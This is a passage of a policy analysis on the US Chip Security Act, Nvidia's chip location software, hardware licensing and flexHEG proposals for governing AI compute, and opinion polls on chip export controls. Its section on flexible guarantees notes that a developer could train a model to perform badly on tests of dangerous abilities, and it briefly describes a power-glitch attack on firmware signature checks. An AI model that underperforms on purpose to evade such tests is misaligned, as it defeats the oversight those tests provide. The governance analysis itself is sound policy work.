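The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a similar warning about the bill's 2025 version in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Charles Wessner and Shruti Sharma, who wrote the paper, do not represent chip companies, and CSIS paid for the work from its general funds. The paper compares the chips with the F-35, an American fighter jet that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because they fear American control through its software. It also describes how China's internet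 regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked or remotely disabled. The regulator attributed those claims to American experts.

The H20 episode supports only part of the trust argument. No American law required tracking at the time, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, yet the Chinese regulator used the American debate as a reason for suspicion. A mandate could strengthen that suspicion, which would persist without one. The F-35 is an imperfect comparison too, because cost and a wish for independence also influenced those governments, and a location check gives Washington much less control over a chip than they feared it would have over their aircraft.

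In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman fears that the three chip bills in the defence package would together drive buyers away, as export rules for satellites did. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, known as ITAR, to keep rocket technology from China. Foreign manufacturers responded by building "ITAR-free" satellites with no American parts. His argument is stronger against the whole package than against the Chip Security Act alone, because a location requirement adds a condition to a sale, while the satellite rules created a new reason to refuse one.

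### Whether the technology is ready

In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the group's president, John Neuffer, said it could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". In July 2025, the association and six other trade groups had written to the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose the bill. They argued that nobody had shown that chip tracking works at global scale or against people trying to defeat it, and that a demonstration under controlled conditions was not enough. According to Transformer, they asked for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before Congress imposed any requirement.

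Wessner and Sharma describe the practical problems in more detail. Some data centres have no outside connection, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing signal often has an innocent explanation. The bill assumed a worldwide network of trusted servers, which did not exist. It also allowed 180 days, while major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years.

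Their point about missing signals is serious, because investigators with few staff could spend their time on idle machines. Their claim that smugglers could fool the checks with artificial delays is weaker, at least for checks that time a signal, since a delay only makes a chip look farther away. Cost is a weak objection by their own figures, which put the firmware update at under $1 million, compared with more than $500 million to design a leading AI chip. They also say the companies' main concern is strategic risk, not technical cost.

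Congress has since addressed several of these objections. A marked-up draft posted by the House Rules Committee requires chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms rather than "outfitted with" them, which leaves room for measures outside the chip. Later versions also allow a year and accept on-site audits, and the March 2026 text that Rehman quotes limits the Commerce Department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. If a company can comply by counting its servers, the requirement is feasible. But this flexibility leaves companies uncertain about what they will have to do, because the department would choose the method after Congress votes.

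### What opponents would do instead

The most common alternative is a larger Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Flynn wants Congress to give BIS more money and staff. Wessner and Sharma would also post BIS officers in places where smugglers reroute chips, such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates, and share customs data with those governments. The trade groups made the same request in their 2025 letter and called a technology requirement a last resort. More investigators could follow payments and shell companies, which no location check can do. But dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case could fool them too, and a larger agency would still need a way to choose which warehouses to visit.

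Second, Wessner and Sharma propose a review by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, before any mandate, as the trade groups had also proposed. The review could settle technical questions that companies and campaigners now argue over with little public testing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls requests for further study a delaying tactic. That suspicion is understandable, but the trade groups' commercial motives don't make testing unnecessary.

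Under voluntary verification, customers who agree to checks would get easier access to chips. Honest buyers might well agree, but smugglers would not, so the checks would catch smugglers only if refusing had consequences. If BIS turned away every buyer who refused, the checks would in practice be mandatory.

Customer checks by cloud providers address remote use, which tracking misses. Wessner and Sharma proposed that the government require such checks, and the BIS rule of November 2026 largely does so. In January, Nvidia's general counsel told officials that one such requirement, attached to H200 sales to China, would be a deal-killer, according to a Semafor report summarised in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Martin reported that the company encouraged Congress on 30 November to write the new cloud rules into law.

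### The objection to export bans themselves

Some opponents object more broadly that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese chipmakers. In remarks prepared for Congress in December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang accepted that national security sets some limits on sales but said that a complete ban would push China to build up its own industry. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* explains the reasoning: Chinese developers who can buy American chips come to depend on them, while those who can't will put their money and engineering effort into rivals such as Huawei. Huang had valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion on an earnings call the year before.

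Huawei's sales have grown. Townhall's contributor says the company shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. In arguing for the bill, the Action Fund assumed that Huawei could make about 200,000 a year, so that figure is either out of date or counts something different. But American controls did not necessarily cause the growth. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that the Chinese government had restricted purchases of some H200 chips that Washington had licensed, which suggests that Beijing wants to replace American chips even when it can buy them.

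Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that China is determined to develop its own chips "one way or another", and that selling it chips would only help it in the meantime. He also has a commercial interest, since chips sold to China could go to Anthropic's competitors.

This dispute is about whom the United States should sell chips to. A location requirement would help officials enforce whatever limits they set, but it would not decide those limits. Someone who thinks the limits are too strict may still oppose the requirement because it would make the limits harder to evade. But a government could sell more chips to China and still want to know where the restricted ones were.

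### How Nvidia changed its position

When Reuters reported on Foster's plans in May 2025, Nvidia had publicly claimed that it could not track its products after selling them. Independent experts told Reuters that it could, and two people with knowledge of Google's operations said that Google tracked the chips in its own data centres. According to former congressional staff members who spoke to Semafor, Nvidia said in 2025 that the location checks the bill required would need entirely new technology and be easy to fool, and its lobbyists warned that tracking would create security weaknesses.

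In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that the company had been demonstrating it privately for months. Nvidia stressed that the software was optional and could not control the chips. It still said in its announcement that its processors "do not have hardware tracking technology". Both statements can be true, since the tool is software that uses security features already in the chip, but they made tracking seem further away than it was.

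In early October 2026 Nvidia was still playing down the known diversion of chips, telling MIT Technology Review that it was "a drop in the ocean" beside the computing power China already had, according to a Spanish-language report by Infobae. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, the Singapore customer under investigation, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. On 30 November Nvidia made the tool compulsory for specialised cloud companies outside the United States. The announcement came on the eve of Huang's appearance before Congress, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*.

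The change undermines the claim that location verification is infeasible, at least for newer chips in connected data centres. Some doubts about readiness remain. The tool covers only about as many processors as a single frontier developer may use, and customers have so far installed it by choice. Nobody has published a test of the tool against a deceptive operator.

Nvidia has also given up part of the consent principle it defended in 2025. A cloud company will know about the software but cannot refuse it and remain a customer in good standing. US government audits will use the information, so a buyer who distrusts Washington has little reason to prefer the company's rule to a legal one. Flynn's distinction between commercial checks and a government mandate therefore seems weak in this case.

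A law would still differ from Nvidia's rule because it would cover AMD and other sellers, and Nvidia could not withdraw it once Congress lost interest. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce its requirement or what happens to companies that don't comply. Supporters can cite that gap as a reason to legislate. Opponents can answer that Nvidia can quickly correct or drop a flawed tool, while exporters would have to wait for the Commerce Department to change a flawed rule.

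Nvidia has not accepted any outside power to disable its chips. Its tool only reads information, so requiring customers to use it is consistent with the company's 2025 argument against kill switches. A licensing bill like Foster's would conflict directly with that argument, because if a chip needs permission to start, someone other than its owner controls whether it works.

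## The case for using chips to limit AI development itself

Chips that work only with permission could be used to enforce safety rules as well as to hinder smuggling. Whoever grants the permission could withhold it from a training run that breaks a rule, whether in the United States or in China. Some AI safety researchers want governments to develop this option before they need it. They think AI could become as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that governments may one day want to limit how fast it advances. They expect no government to hold back unless it can check that its rivals are holding back too, and they think governments could use chips to check.

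### Why rivals would want the check in the hardware

If the United States and China agreed to cap the compute used to train any one model, each would worry that the other was cheating. Inspectors could visit the data centres, but seeing enough to confirm that a developer is keeping to the limit may also show them how its model works. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) warn that this much openness could hand technology to a competitor and make the race worse. A neutral inspector who reported only whether each side had complied would solve the problem, but they doubt that the major powers could find one they all trusted. They propose having the chips themselves do this checking. The British research agency ARIA commissioned their report, the first of three.

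Governments can't yet get the same assurance by examining a finished model. In a brief on verification, the UN's scientific advisory board (2025) says that current methods cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings to other parties. It calls compute one of the most promising things to check instead.

A rule enforced by the chip itself could also work where the threat of punishment fails. A terrorist group may not care about penalties, and a powerful state may be able to ignore them, but the chip could still block the prohibited job. Because the rules would be software, governments could change them as new risks appeared without negotiating another treaty.

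### How offline licensing would work

The simplest design needs no new hardware. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) describes offline licensing that a chip maker could deliver through an update to firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. Each licence is a small file that identifies one chip, includes a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles, the basic ticks of a processor. The regulator signs it with a private key. Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

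1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
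4. The meter counts down as the chip works, and at zero the chip goes back to the first step.

The chip counts cycles because Petrie wanted only to turn it on or off. It cannot distinguish a prohibited training run from a weather forecast, so the regulator has to make that judgement when deciding whom to license. But if researchers found a very dangerous capability in a new model, regulators could issue licences more slowly to everyone. *Near-Term Enforcement* presents this as a secondary use, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents it as the main benefit, because licences would give governments or international bodies a "pause button" that worked on chips already installed.

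Petrie estimated that a chip maker could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, because Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 already has the necessary security features. The firmware version is weaker against someone with physical access to the chip, who can disturb its power supply at the exact moment it checks a signature and sometimes make a false signature pass. Petrie thought such attacks would be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, as a large training run would require.

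A pause could also take effect slowly. The secure memory that records used licences may have room for only tens or hundreds of entries, so each licence might have to last longer than a week. Owners could also save up licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent hoarding, Petrie proposes making each chip prove that it has used its old licences before it gets new ones. Even then, a regulator could not stop a chip until its last licence ran out.

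### Flexible guarantees

A more ambitious design would check what a chip is doing as well as whether it has permission to run. Petrie and three co-authors call it a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It relies on a guarantee processor, a separate monitor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip.

The guarantee processors in a data centre could add up the work of thousands of chips and sign a statement that a model took less than a given amount of compute to train. The statement would not reveal the exact amount, the model or the data. If someone broke into the enclosure, a separate circuit would wipe the keys used to sign these statements, and could blow tiny fuses to ruin the chip. This circuit would have no connection to the guarantee processor, so nobody could set it off remotely. Petrie and colleagues would publish the whole design so every government could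 search it for backdoors.

The owner could use the system only to prove things to others, or the system could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run above a certain size unless the model passed safety tests along the way. Depending on the configuration, either the owner alone or a group of states could change the rules. The processor might also require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip if the owner did not install it.

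A chip could not distinguish some harmful uses from legitimate ones. For example, a program that searches software for weaknesses does the same computation whether its user wants to fix them or exploit them. Safety tests are also unreliable, because a developer could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues call that a very difficult open problem. Chips could therefore reliably enforce only crude rules, such as a cap on total compute.

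### What rival states would be agreeing to

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third report in the series, compares two kinds of agreement. In the first, chips only produce evidence, and a state that sees a rival break the agreement responds by other means, probably by abandoning it too. In the second, chips enforce common rules that nobody can change without signatures from all or most of the participating states. A government could not leave the second kind overnight, although one with its own chip factories could gradually replace the restricted chips.

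Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on evidence alone would probably last longer than one enforced by locking chips. If chips were locked and one state secretly learned to unlock its own, its rivals' chips would stay locked, and that state could refuse to sign the update that would unlock them. Under an agreement based on evidence alone, the rivals could start racing again as soon as they noticed the cheating.

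Either kind of agreement would last only if states expected to do worse by cheating. Aarne and Petrie model two states that can keep to an agreement or race. They find that the agreement could hold if the first to cheat had at most a 75 percent chance of winning, racing carried at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and each state valued victory at around 1.5 times the present balance of power.

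In a simplified calculation with these numbers, the present balance is worth 1, victory 1.5, defeat 0 and catastrophe −1, though the last two values are only illustrative. Cheating is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1, or about 0.91, which is less than the 1 that each state already has. If a government values victory at 2, cheating is worth 1.25 and it will cheat. The agreement therefore depends on leaders believing that racing is dangerous, which chips cannot ensure.

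The two sides would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own guarantee processor. Every device would contain both, and a lock would close if their outputs differed. In their example, this duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 percent to 10 percent. Inspectors would also test finished devices at random. If they examined one in 1,000 and a saboteur had slipped in 1,000 bad ones, they would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>). With only 100 bad devices, the chance falls to about 10 percent. Sampling is therefore much better at catching a state running a huge secret training project than one trying to steal a model, since a thief might need only one compromised device.

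The hardware would let the two sides rely less on trust, but a treaty would still need an international body to monitor chip factories and keep a register of powerful chips, and intelligence agencies to look for secret data centres.

### How much of this exists

Ansari's April 2026 feasibility study rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Some appear at more than one level because their simple versions are much closer to use than their secure ones.

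| Readiness, according to Ansari | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records; power monitoring; on-site inspection; export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by signal delay; chip registers; customer checks |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; proof of how a developer trained a model; flexHEGs; licences enforced by hardware; off-switches |
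| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' signatures; limits on linking built into chips |

Two items in the second row have since progressed. Nvidia has put location software into commercial use, and BIS has issued its rule on customer checks. The mechanisms that a treaty would need most are in the third row, and Ansari calls this mismatch the study's central finding. As of April, nobody had manufactured a flexHEG or Petrie's scattered security blocks, or tested either against physical attack. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, so they could miss progress inside chip companies or intelligence agencies.

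Governments get their leverage from the concentration of chipmaking, which Ansari estimates could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. The most important mechanisms would take six to eight years or more to develop and spread.

The advocates' own estimate is only slightly shorter, at 3.7 to 7.9 years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) allows one to four years to add the hardware to all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for frontier work. The second part assumes that companies keep buying chips at the recent rapid pace, since old chips matter for longer if fewer new ones arrive. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks out of reach for anything built into the chip. They also suggest quicker substitutes, such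 as replacing the network card that connects a server to others with one that does the checking.

Advocates want to start now mainly because of these delays. If a government waits for a frightening incident before funding the work, it may need the chips years before they exist. Ansari also supports funding the research but warns against passing laws that depend on mechanisms nobody has built. The immediate choice for governments is therefore whether to fund prototypes and security standards, a much smaller commitment than a mandate.

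### Who would hold the keys

Whoever issues the licences can stop the chips, and most of the companies that could build the system are American. Ansari considers this a political objection that better engineering cannot remove. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which many proposals take as a model, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot switch off a reactor. A country that imports its chips would accept a dependence on the licence issuer that it does not accept for nuclear power.

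Lennart Heim, a researcher who has helped make the case for governing AI through compute, has repeatedly warned of the risks of doing so. In an article Ansari cites, Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield say that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and that centralised control of compute could entrench existing inequalities of power. In a 2024 paper Ansari summarises, Sastry, Heim and colleagues say that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could misuse tools such as chip registers, and call remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative". These warnings carry particular weight because these researchers think compute is one of the better places to govern AI.

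The usual answer is to divide control of the keys. Petrie would not let chip makers make licensing decisions, because they have a conflict of interest, and suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which covers the scattered-block design, adds separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key could not unlock them all. It also calls for backup keys in several places, because chips would stop working permanently if an attacker destroyed every key that could license them.

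If states divide the keys, the number of signatures a licence needs determines who is protected. If five states share the keys and a licence needs all five signatures, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If a licence needs only one signature, a chip keeps working until all five refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring only one signature for licences, so that no state could disable another's chips by itself. But each state could then keep its own chips running through a pause by signing for them. Aarne and Petrie would require several states to agree on changes to the common rules.

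They would also permanently exempt some computing from the regulators' control. A chip in a small cluster with a slow network connection could run anything, and a model that the authorities had approved as safe could keep running forever. The restrictions would apply only to specialised AI chips, not to phones or personal computers. No government has agreed to any of this, and Ansari notes that nobody has worked out a detailed design for sharing the power to disable chips.

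These proposals protect states from one another better than they protect people from their own governments. Aarne and Petrie accept that if a national government issued the licences for chips in its territory, it would gain substantial power over individual users and could abuse it. An authoritarian government could refuse licences to a critical university or an independent company. Such governments would probably also have a say over the international rules, since a treaty on frontier AI would achieve little without China. Aarne and Petrie reply that chips that only supply evidence would give governments no new means of coercion. This is a good reason to prefer verification to enforcement, but it does not defend licensing.

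### Surveillance of lawful computing

Heim also co-wrote *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a survey with many authors, not all of whom endorsed everything in it. The survey says that hardware that lets governments see into the largest private AI projects could also let them spy unreasonably on people using the same chips for legitimate purposes.

FlexHEGs are partly an attempt to answer this. They would keep the underlying records private, let users know what each check revealed, and let them decline an unlawful demand. But a right to refuse offers little protection if the government can withhold a licence from anyone who refuses. Ansari also thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible, because an inspector cannot check details that the chip conceals.

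### Older chips and better methods

Anyone with enough unrestricted chips could ignore the system. Governments could register large stocks of these chips and require a firmware update where the hardware supports one. Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt consumer graphics cards. They accept that some groups would always find modest amounts of unmonitored compute, and say the system could reliably govern only the most compute-intensive models.

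Better training methods are harder to deal with because they make any given limit less effective. Ansari describes several ways around a cap on training compute. A developer can train a large model in secret, never release it, and use its answers to teach a smaller model that stays under the limit. Adapting an existing model usually takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it, and a model can also improve by using more compute when it answers a question. Some start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. These models are far smaller than frontier ones, but the method weakens the assumption that a large training run needs a big, visible building.

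Regulators could respond by lowering the cap, but each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary businesses under the rules. Petrie and colleagues instead suggest encrypting models trained on flexHEG chips so that they run only on approved chips of the same kind, which would keep the most capable models under the controls after training. This would not restrict models trained elsewhere. On this evidence, hardware limits could delay dangerous capabilities, perhaps by years, but could not permanently prevent them. The case for building hardware limits therefore depends on how much a government values that delay.

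### Why support for tracking does not carry over

Location checks report where exported chips are. The controls in this section would also apply to American laboratories, could stop a chip from working, and might give foreign governments a say in which training runs go ahead. Many supporters of the Chip Security Act want to keep the United States ahead of China, while an agreement to limit training would restrain both countries. Senators who vote to track exported chips have therefore not agreed to let China block American training runs. People who tell pollsters that AI should slow down have not endorsed any particular mechanism either.

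The same caution applies to people inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The programmer Simon Willison lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, and Fortune (2026) found its language careful and slightly vague. The letter doesn't specify any tools, so a signatory could have had inspections or shared reporting in mind just as well as verification through chips. It shows that many people who build these systems want the option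 of slowing down, but not that they would accept a lock on their own employer's chips.

Some of the technology would still serve both purposes, and the researchers say so. Petrie and colleagues describe a path that starts with commercial security features and export controls and leads to international oversight once major governments become alarmed. They recommend location verification in export rules as one way to create demand for the hardware. A lawmaker who supports the first step only to catch smugglers can reasonably ask for a law that rules out later steps, or at least requires a new vote before anyone takes them.

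## What opinion polls show

Americans tell pollsters by wide margins that they want to keep advanced AI chips from China. Pollsters have asked much less about how to do it. Only one published poll appears to have named the Chip Security Act, and respondents got a one-sentence description of the bill. No published poll appears to have asked about a shut-off, an offline licence or a limit on training enforced by chips.

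The results of the poll on the Act are in *Export Control Toplines* (2026) from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit that does research and polling on advanced AI. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank, asked a month earlier whether the United States should sell AI chips to China at all. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, asked in November about pausing Nvidia's sales in China, and Common Dreams published its press release as *New Poll* (2026). An older AIPI survey asked about Chinese companies that rent American computing power through the cloud.

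| Sponsor | Dates | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | 18 June 2026 | 1,023 likely voters | Support or oppose the Chip Security Act | 60% support, 15% oppose, 24% not sure |
| American Compass, with YouGov | 1–5 May 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Sell China the best AI chips, only older ones, or none | 9% the best, 33% only older ones, 58% none |
| Demand Progress, with YouGov Blue | 13–17 November 2026 | 1,000 voters | Pause Nvidia's sales to China during an investigation | 64% would pause them |
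| AIPI | 3 May, before the 2024 election | 1,053 people | Restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing | 61% yes, 10% no, 30% don't know |

### The June poll on the Chip Security Act

AIPI told respondents that the bill would make exporters of advanced AI chips "add checks and report signs that chips are being sent to banned countries" or users. Republicans supported it by 68 percent, Democrats by 57 percent and independents by 54 percent. Supporters would still have been a majority if everyone who was unsure had opposed the bill. The margin of error for the whole sample was 3.9 points. AIPI asked about the bill before any other policy question, so nothing earlier in the survey had prompted respondents to think about national security.

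The bill's own name did that, however, since respondents had to choose between "Support the Chip Security Act" and "Oppose the Chip Security Act". They were told very little about what the bill would do. A "check" might be a form, an inspector's visit or a signal from the chip. AIPI did not mention location tracking, cost, privacy or the risk of a security flaw, and it gave no argument against the bill. It did not mention a shut-off either, so the poll does not show support for one.

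Some of this vagueness comes from the bill, which by June left the choice of method open, and "checks" fairly describes every method it would accept. AIPI (2026) changed the word to "security checks" in its press release, but no respondent saw that phrase.

The same people gave similar answers about two other chip bills. The AI Overwatch Act, which would strengthen congressional oversight of chip exports, got 66 percent support and 13 percent opposition. The Match Act, which would hold companies in allied countries to American rules on selling chipmaking equipment to China, got 63 percent support and 14 percent opposition. The bills would do very different things, so the similar totals suggest that many people were expressing a general wish to keep technology from rivals. Respondents did distinguish between the bills to some extent, with Republican support ranging from 68 to 77 percent across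 the three.

Agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever a pollster proposes, may have added to the support, especially if respondents had not thought about the subject. Pollsters can reduce this bias by asking people to choose between two aims, because neither answer is a plain yes. When AIPI did this later in the survey, 64 percent preferred "Restricting sales when needed to protect U.S. national security", while 25 percent preferred helping American companies sell more technology and compete abroad. The phrase "when needed" weakens the test, since few people would oppose a restriction that security requires. AIPI's release described the losing option as chip sales "maximized for exports", which sounds more extreme than the wording respondents saw.

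AIPI did not ask whether people had heard of the Act. A quarter of respondents had no opinion on it, and education seems to have made little difference. In AIPI's *Export Control Crosstabs* (2026), 26 percent of college graduates were unsure, compared with 23 percent of everyone else. Women were twice as likely as men to be unsure (32 percent compared with 16 percent). That explains most of the gap between men's support (69 percent) and women's (53 percent), because among people who had an opinion, about 82 percent of men and 78 percent of women supported the Act.

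The difference between age groups is larger. The Act had the support of 43 percent of people aged 18 to 34, compared with 76 percent of those aged 65 and over. The difference remains when unsure respondents are excluded, with support at about 61 percent in the youngest group and 90 percent in the oldest. The youngest adults were almost evenly split between restricting sales (43 percent) and promoting them (41 percent). A national majority for the Act therefore depends heavily on older voters.

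### How far Americans would restrict sales

American Compass gave respondents arguments on both sides, which makes its questions more informative than AIPI's single sentence. Its pollster, YouGov, first asked whether the United States should sell AI chips to China or prohibit their sale. It then described a middle course, selling chips a year or two behind the best, with one argument for it and one against. Respondents could keep their first answer or switch to the middle course. The poll did not offer "don't know" as an answer.

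The arguments were slightly uneven. Respondents first read that the United States was far ahead of China in AI chips. The argument for selling was that American companies would come to lead the Chinese market. The argument for a ban included a direct rebuttal, that China would never let an American company control its market, but the argument for selling included no rebuttal to the case for a ban. The first question left out Nvidia's main argument, that a ban pushes China to build its own chips. The second question used it as a reason not to sell older chips, on the grounds that China would develop alternatives anyway.

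A total ban had the support of 67 percent of Republicans, 55 percent of independents and 50 percent of Democrats. The firmest finding is that only 9 percent of respondents would sell China the best chips. The middle group of 33 percent is harder to interpret because it combines people who first wanted to sell with people who first wanted a ban, and American Compass did not publish the split. The middle option also resembles the Trump administration's policy of licensing the H200, which is powerful but not Nvidia's best chip.

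In this poll, 69 percent of baby boomers supported a ban, compared with 45 percent of millennials and 39 percent of Generation Z, although only 122 respondents were from Generation Z. Two pollsters asking different questions have therefore found younger Americans much less willing than older ones to restrict chips.

The same survey found that 66 percent wanted President Trump to seek a deal with China that would increase economic cooperation, while 12 percent wanted a hard line. Among respondents who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip sales, 55 percent still wanted more cooperation. Similarly, in a poll that month by NPR, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos, seven in ten respondents would prohibit American companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, but 62 percent opposed significantly reducing trade with it, according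 to APR's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026).

These views are compatible, since someone can want cheap Chinese goods and still object to selling China AI chips. But chip controls could damage the wider relationship with China, and neither pollster asked people whether they would give up the controls or the relationship.

The 66 percent for cooperation also reflects the answers available. Later in May, YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026) asked 1,068 adult citizens whether the United States should seek a closer or more distant relationship with China, and also offered "no change" and "not sure." Thirty-five percent chose closer, 15 percent more distant, 22 percent no change and 29 percent not sure. The questions differ, since American Compass asked about an economic deal at a coming summit. Still, many people who want things left as they are probably chose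 cooperation because American Compass gave them no such option.

YouGov found a lot of uncertainty about technology too. Asked whether American companies should share AI research with Chinese ones, 53 percent said no, 10 percent said yes and 36 percent were not sure. On a question about defending Taiwan, 54 percent chose the option "do not know enough about the topic to say." AIPI found that 24 percent were unsure about the Chip Security Act, but that share might have been much higher if the poll had offered a similar option, since chip verification is in the news far less often than Taiwan.

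AIPI's older survey did include arguments for both sides and a "don't know" option in a question about compute controls. Supporters argued that Chinese companies were renting from Google or Amazon the computing power that export rules stopped them from buying. Opponents argued that a restriction would speed up Chinese chipmaking and harm business relations. Sixty-one percent wanted a restriction, outnumbering opponents six to one, and 30 percent were undecided. This is useful evidence of public support for the aim of the November 2026 cloud rule. But AIPI did not ask about the customer checks the rule relies on, which people may dislike even if they favour shutting out Chinese companies.

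### Polling during the Nvidia scandal

Demand Progress began its poll the day after Jensen Huang resigned following reports about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. American intelligence agencies suspected her of spying for China, which China denies. Newspapers were treating the affair as a national emergency, and *Jensen Huang Is a White House Scandal*, an opinion column in Hindustan Times, compared its possible scale to Watergate's.

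The Economist and YouGov polled Americans over almost the same days. YouGov's *54% of Americans think Jensen Huang’s affair with Alice Huang has compromised* (2026) also reports that 17 percent thought the affair had not harmed national security and 29 percent took neither view. The Economist and YouGov polled again from 27 to 30 November, after Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang. YouGov's *Americans are about twice as likely to say reinstating Jensen Huang was* (2026) reports that about twice as many respondents called his return a bad idea as a good one. President Trump's involvement in it drew 19 percent approval and 60 percent disapproval.

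Those polls measured opinions of Huang, Nvidia and Trump. They provide very little evidence about support for chip tracking, since a person can think Huang should have stayed away and have no view on how to verify a server's location. They do show the public mood when people answered Demand Progress's question.

That question was also easy to agree with. A pause during an investigation is temporary and has a stated reason, so someone who normally favours chip sales could accept it as a precaution. The release's headline, that voters want to pause Nvidia's sales to China, does not mention that the pause would be during an investigation. Demand Progress also reported broad support for investigating Nvidia, Huang and Trump, which suggests that the poll was as much about the scandal as about export policy.

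AIPI and American Compass had found majority support for restrictions months before the scandal, so the scandal did not create that majority. It may have enlarged the majority or made people feel more strongly, but the size of any effect is unknown because no pollster asked the same question before and after. The June and November figures are both 64 percent by coincidence, since they come from different questions. The second Economist poll ended on the day Nvidia announced compulsory tracking for some foreign customers, so none of these results reflects that change or Huang's later admission to senators that smuggling happens.

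Opinion on AI hardware can change quickly. Common Dreams' *'I've Never Seen This'* cites an Embold Research poll, published by Heatmap, in which 75 percent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, up from 42 percent a year earlier. People worry about noise and electricity bills from data centres, while exported chips affect them much less directly. Still, the size of the shift suggests that the views polled on one day in June may not be settled, particularly if tracking later causes a security breach or a large smuggling case becomes widely known.

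### What the sponsors wanted to know

The groups that paid for the three 2026 chip polls had reasons to welcome the results. AIPI's director presented its poll as proof that voters support "smart export controls". American Compass campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Demand Progress was pressing for investigations. No chip company appears to have published a competing poll on the Chip Security Act.

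A poll can be accurate even if its sponsor has an interest in the result. American Compass printed its full wording and published the result on economic cooperation, which does not help a campaign to separate the two economies. Sponsors have more influence over which questions get asked. TechNet, a technology industry group, surveyed 1,978 registered voters in November 2025. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) led with the 75 percent who wanted a single national AI policy and the 69 percent who were concerned that other countries were moving faster. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, paid for a survey with the opposite emphasis. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that the survey found AI guardrails and copyright protection to be more popular than leading China in technology.

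In November 2024, TechNet and the pollster Morning Consult surveyed 4,005 adults and found that 62 percent supported banning exports of AI products to hostile countries, according to Axios. That is close to what AIPI and American Compass found about chips, even though TechNet's members include companies with products to sell. NPR's poll points the same way. Because sponsors with different interests got similar results, broad support for keeping sensitive technology from China looks solid. The evidence of support for the Chip Security Act itself is weaker, because it comes from one sentence in a one-day poll by a single sponsor.

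### Why support for limiting AI is not support for chip controls

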